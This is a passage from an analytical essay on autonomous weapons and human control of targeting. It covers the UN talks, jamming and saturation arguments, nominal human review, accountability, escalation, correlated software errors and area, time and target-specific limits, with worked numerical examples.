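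Early on 21 November, the conference settled for having a group of experts draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The group will also recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "develop" the text instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes a campaigner who called the result "pushing the can down the road". The agreement commits the main military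 powers to work on a text, but it does not yet place any new obligations on armies.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, a call for negotiations won the support of 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Governments also went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

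Even a strong treaty might not cover most of the systems used in recent wars, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. With Maven and Lavender, officers formally approved the targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to these systems, however little the officers checked.

### Jammed links and saturation attacks

Some arguments for letting machines decide do not depend on making the whole chain faster. The most practical is that jamming can cut an operator's control of a drone. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming does this. An army that requires human approval for every attack may lose many of its drones without hitting a target.

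The answer depends on whether the link fails before or after the operator marks a target. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones, 15 before that point and 45 after.

| Rule after the link fails | Drones that can still attack | Targets a machine chose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 40 | 0 |
| Continue to the target the operator marked | 85 | 0 |
| Choose a target if the operator had not marked one | 100 | 15 |

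Most of the gain comes from letting drones finish attacks that a person has already chosen, though nobody can then call them off. Letting the machine choose targets adds only the last 15, and only those carry the risk that it picks the wrong object. If the enemy's jammers reached farther, more drones would lose contact before their operators saw anything, and the case for letting machines choose would be stronger. An army can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, although the cable limits the drone's range.

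A saturation attack overwhelms defenders with numbers. If 60 drones reach a base over two minutes and one operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 24 shots. More operators would help, but the attacker may be able to add drones more cheaply than the defender can add trained staff.

In air defence, giving the machine control of individual shots is easy to justify, because the operator can approve a rule for a whole group of incoming objects, such as firing at any small object that approaches from the sea below a certain height. American policy already makes an exception for such defences. Extending that exception to attacks on towns would be dangerous, because no comparable rule can separate targets there from everything else. Even in air defence, the rule has to exclude friendly aircraft, and Patriot's rules failed to do this in 2003.

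### Opponents who accept no limits

The remark about adversaries in the Financial Times expresses a real fear that a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, in which case its restraint will have protected nobody. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax their limits.

This argument needs evidence that human approval causes the disadvantage. If a Russian force lets drones choose targets because of jamming, it gains from attacks that would otherwise fail. A force that lets software attack everything it identifies as a launcher may fire most of its missiles at buses and decoys. Copying the opponent makes sense only in the first case.

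Each side must also obey the law even if the other breaks it. Britain would still have to distinguish civilians from soldiers when fighting an enemy that did not. Those who favour replacing the human decider can reply that they want to keep this duty but have a machine carry it out, so the question is again whether the machine can do so well enough.

Where autonomy does give a large advantage, a state that limits it alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage. This is a reason to invest in defences, but also to negotiate a treaty, because two rivals might each accept limits if they could trust the other to keep them. That trust would be hard to establish because, while inspectors can count missiles, a drone that waits for human approval may differ from one that does not by only a line of software, which its owner can change overnight.

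### Human error and nominal review

Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some want revenge. A machine has none of these states and does not need to fire to protect itself, so an army could program it to wait until a target's identity was clear. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than people in the same conditions, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

Part of that benefit does not require a machine to decide, because a person who operates a drone from a distance is also out of danger and can wait. The comparison also has to include the whole task. Software that is better than a person at recognising a tank in clear weather may be worse at recognising that its crew has surrendered. If a wartime test of people and the machine on the same cases showed that the machine was clearly better at distinguishing civilians as well as at hitting targets, this would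 be a strong argument for letting it decide.

One argument for replacing the human decider is that some human review is already nominal, as with the Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval. If reviewers approve without checking, removing them loses no protection. It may even be more honest, because nobody could claim afterwards that a person had checked.

But if human review has become a formality, that is also a reason to improve it. An officer who now has 20 seconds per target could have three minutes if commanders reduced the number of targets or added staff. An army that removes the post also loses the people and training that effective review would need. Even a hurried officer can halt the operation after noticing that the target list contains many schools.

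Supporters of replacement can fairly ask how long an army should wait for that repair. If commanders will not provide the time, the officer's signature may do harm, because it makes a machine's decision look like a human one. The army should then either make a real check possible or admit that it is using an autonomous system and test it to the standard for such systems.

### Context and responsibility

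Those who want AI only to assist people usually point first to context that a person knows, such as the soldier's knowledge of the bakery's white vans in the earlier example. The ICRC gives the example of a fighter who is surrendering. An image of him with his rifle at his feet may be almost identical to one of a man about to pick his rifle up.

In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission that questioned whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. Vesti.bg reports that he has since changed his mind and now thinks generative AI can assess what a drone operator considers, such as whether the target is legitimate and whether civilians would die. He wants the existing military rules put into a form that a machine can apply, rather than new ethics.

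Language models have made it easier for software to use varied information, so the old claim that a machine can only match shapes is out of date. Omand's view is still an informed opinion rather than a test result. A convincing test would compare the software with trained operators who saw the same images of staged surrenders, false surrenders and civilians carrying tools, in poor light and with several sensors missing. The operators might do badly too, because a person watching blurred video from 100 km away has little context to inform their judgement.

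Accountability is a separate reason to keep a human decision-maker. An officer who approves a strike can explain it, face a court and lose their command, while punishing a program achieves nothing. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or, before some courts, recklessness. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians because of a fault that nobody foresaw, there may be no one to convict, although the state would still be responsible under international law.

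However, a commander who switches on a weapon without knowing how it behaves can be reckless, so replacing the person who approves each strike does not always leave a gap in responsibility. There can also be a gap when a person does approve the strike. People approved the attack on the school in Minab, yet nine months later the American government had not publicly explained its cause. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that officials told Bloomberg that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. An officer may then believe that the software checks the intelligence, while the company believes that the officer does.

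Accountability therefore requires the army to name who is responsible for the database, the software's settings, the check and the order, because a signature at the end is not enough. The army also has to keep a record that investigators can use. The British catalogue includes a request to industry for an auditable record of the digital decision chain. A complete log would show what happened, which could make a partly automatic system easier to investigate than a headquarters where people made the decision aloud. People would still have to decide who was to blame.

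### Escalation

Automatic systems on two sides can react to each other and start a fight that nobody intended. For example, one army's drone might cross a border by mistake and be jammed by the other army's system. The first army's software then classes the jamming as an attack and fires at the jammer. Both systems may have followed their rules correctly. A person might instead call the other side, or wait to see whether the drone turned back.

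The usual historical example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles, and told his superiors so. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

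One success does not show how people usually behave, and the crew of the USS Vincennes decided wrongly. Designers can also limit machines in ways that are hard to impose on frightened people. For example, a border system might be allowed to jam and shoot down drones but be unable to fire at a crewed aircraft or across the border.

If both armies had such a ceiling, the exchange above would stop at the jamming. The ceiling works less well if the enemy learns where it is and operates just below it. Someone must then have authority to go higher. Human delay is most valuable in that decision, because a few minutes spent finding out what the other side intended could prevent a war.

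### The same error many times

A tired officer usually affects only the strikes on one shift, but a flaw in shared software affects every unit that uses it. Suppose an army carries out 300 strikes a day, and people deciding alone would get 15 of them (5%) wrong. Software would normally get six (2%) wrong, but a new enemy decoy would raise that to 90 a day (30%) until someone noticed.

| | People | Software with three bad days |
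|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes on a normal day | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong strikes on a bad day | 15 | 90 |
| Total over 100 days | 1,500 | 852 |

The software does better over the whole period, although its worst three days cause nearly a third of its wrong strikes. It would lose its advantage if it had 11 or more bad days. Supporters of replacement can add that engineers could correct every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of officers takes months. People also make the same mistake together when they share a database or a bad rule, as the Patriot crews did.

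In the table, bad days happen by chance. An enemy who found the flaw could wait to exploit it until the first day of an offensive, or use it to draw missiles towards a hospital. The average number of errors would then be a poor guide to the danger. An army can reduce the risk by using different software in different units, testing new versions on a few units first and keeping reviewers who use other information. Each of these measures takes some extra time or money.

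### Limits set in advance

A commander can keep some control without approving every strike by limiting what a weapon is able to do. The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. Al Bayan reports that for other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the kind of target, the area and the length of time, along with an effective way to switch the weapon off.

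Limits on area and time work because they reduce the number of harmless objects a weapon meets. Suppose the weapon wrongly identifies 2% of civilian vehicles as launchers and its errors are independent. The chance that it would misidentify at least one among n civilian vehicles is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If the software searches an area with 100 civilian vehicles, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is 87%. If the commander confines the search to a side road with ten, the chance falls to 18%, because the software has fewer civilian vehicles to assess, though it is no more accurate. A short time limit also keeps the commander's information about the road from going out of date.

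A weapon confined to one road will miss a launcher on the next. Commanders under pressure may widen the area until it barely restricts the weapon, so an army needs a rule about who may widen it. An 18% chance of picking a civilian vehicle may still be too high for any commander to accept.

### Rules that vary by target

Another compromise gives machines more freedom against some targets than others. American policy already does this by excepting supervised base defences that do not target people. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people draws a similar line. A fuller set of rules might look like this:

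| Target | Typical mistake | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile, far from civilian air routes | Hitting a friendly aircraft | A person sets the limits, supervises and can stop the system |
| Military vehicle in empty country | Hitting a civilian vehicle or a crew that has surrendered | A person approves the target unless the commander has tightly limited the area and time |
| Vehicle in a town | Killing people nearby | A person with independent information approves each strike |
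| Building on a planned list | Relying on an old file | A person checks a recent image and other records |
| Individual person | Missing a surrender, or attacking a civilian | A person decides and keeps watching until impact |

This arrangement matches the safeguard to the likely mistake. Planned strikes on buildings get the slowest check because they can usually wait, and that check covers the file because errors like the one at Minab begin there.

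The weakness is at the boundaries between areas with different rules. A weapon that hunts tanks on farmland may follow one into a village, where a stricter rule applies. Its software then has to recognise the village, and if it fails to, it may apply the wrong rule. Designers can avoid some of these errors by using fixed map boundaries, which a machine can check easily while its navigation works, but a map will not show changes such as refugees moving into an empty barn.

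### Supervising the system instead of each strike

Omand expects people to move from approving individual attacks to supervising machines that follow a moral framework set by humans. Santoro similarly proposes that operators watch for signs that a system is going wrong. People would have time for this kind of supervision. A supervisor cannot examine 300 targets an hour but might notice that an unusual share of them are near schools.

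However, supervisors need to see results before they can detect a problem. Suppose a system's share of wrong strikes has jumped from 5% to 30%, and investigators check a random sample of 20 recent strikes. If the army stops the system whenever they find at least four mistakes, it will catch the problem about 89% of the time and will stop a system still at 5% less than 2% of the time. This is a good test, but those 20 strikes would already include about six wrong ones, and the system may have made hundreds more strikes while the investigators worked.

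Checking after the event is therefore better suited to limiting damage than to preventing it. An army could test the system first on recorded cases and begin with targets far from civilians. It could also keep requiring individual approval for any strike that might kill a non-combatant. The alarm would still depend on investigators finding out who died, which is difficult for a force that does not record civilian harm.
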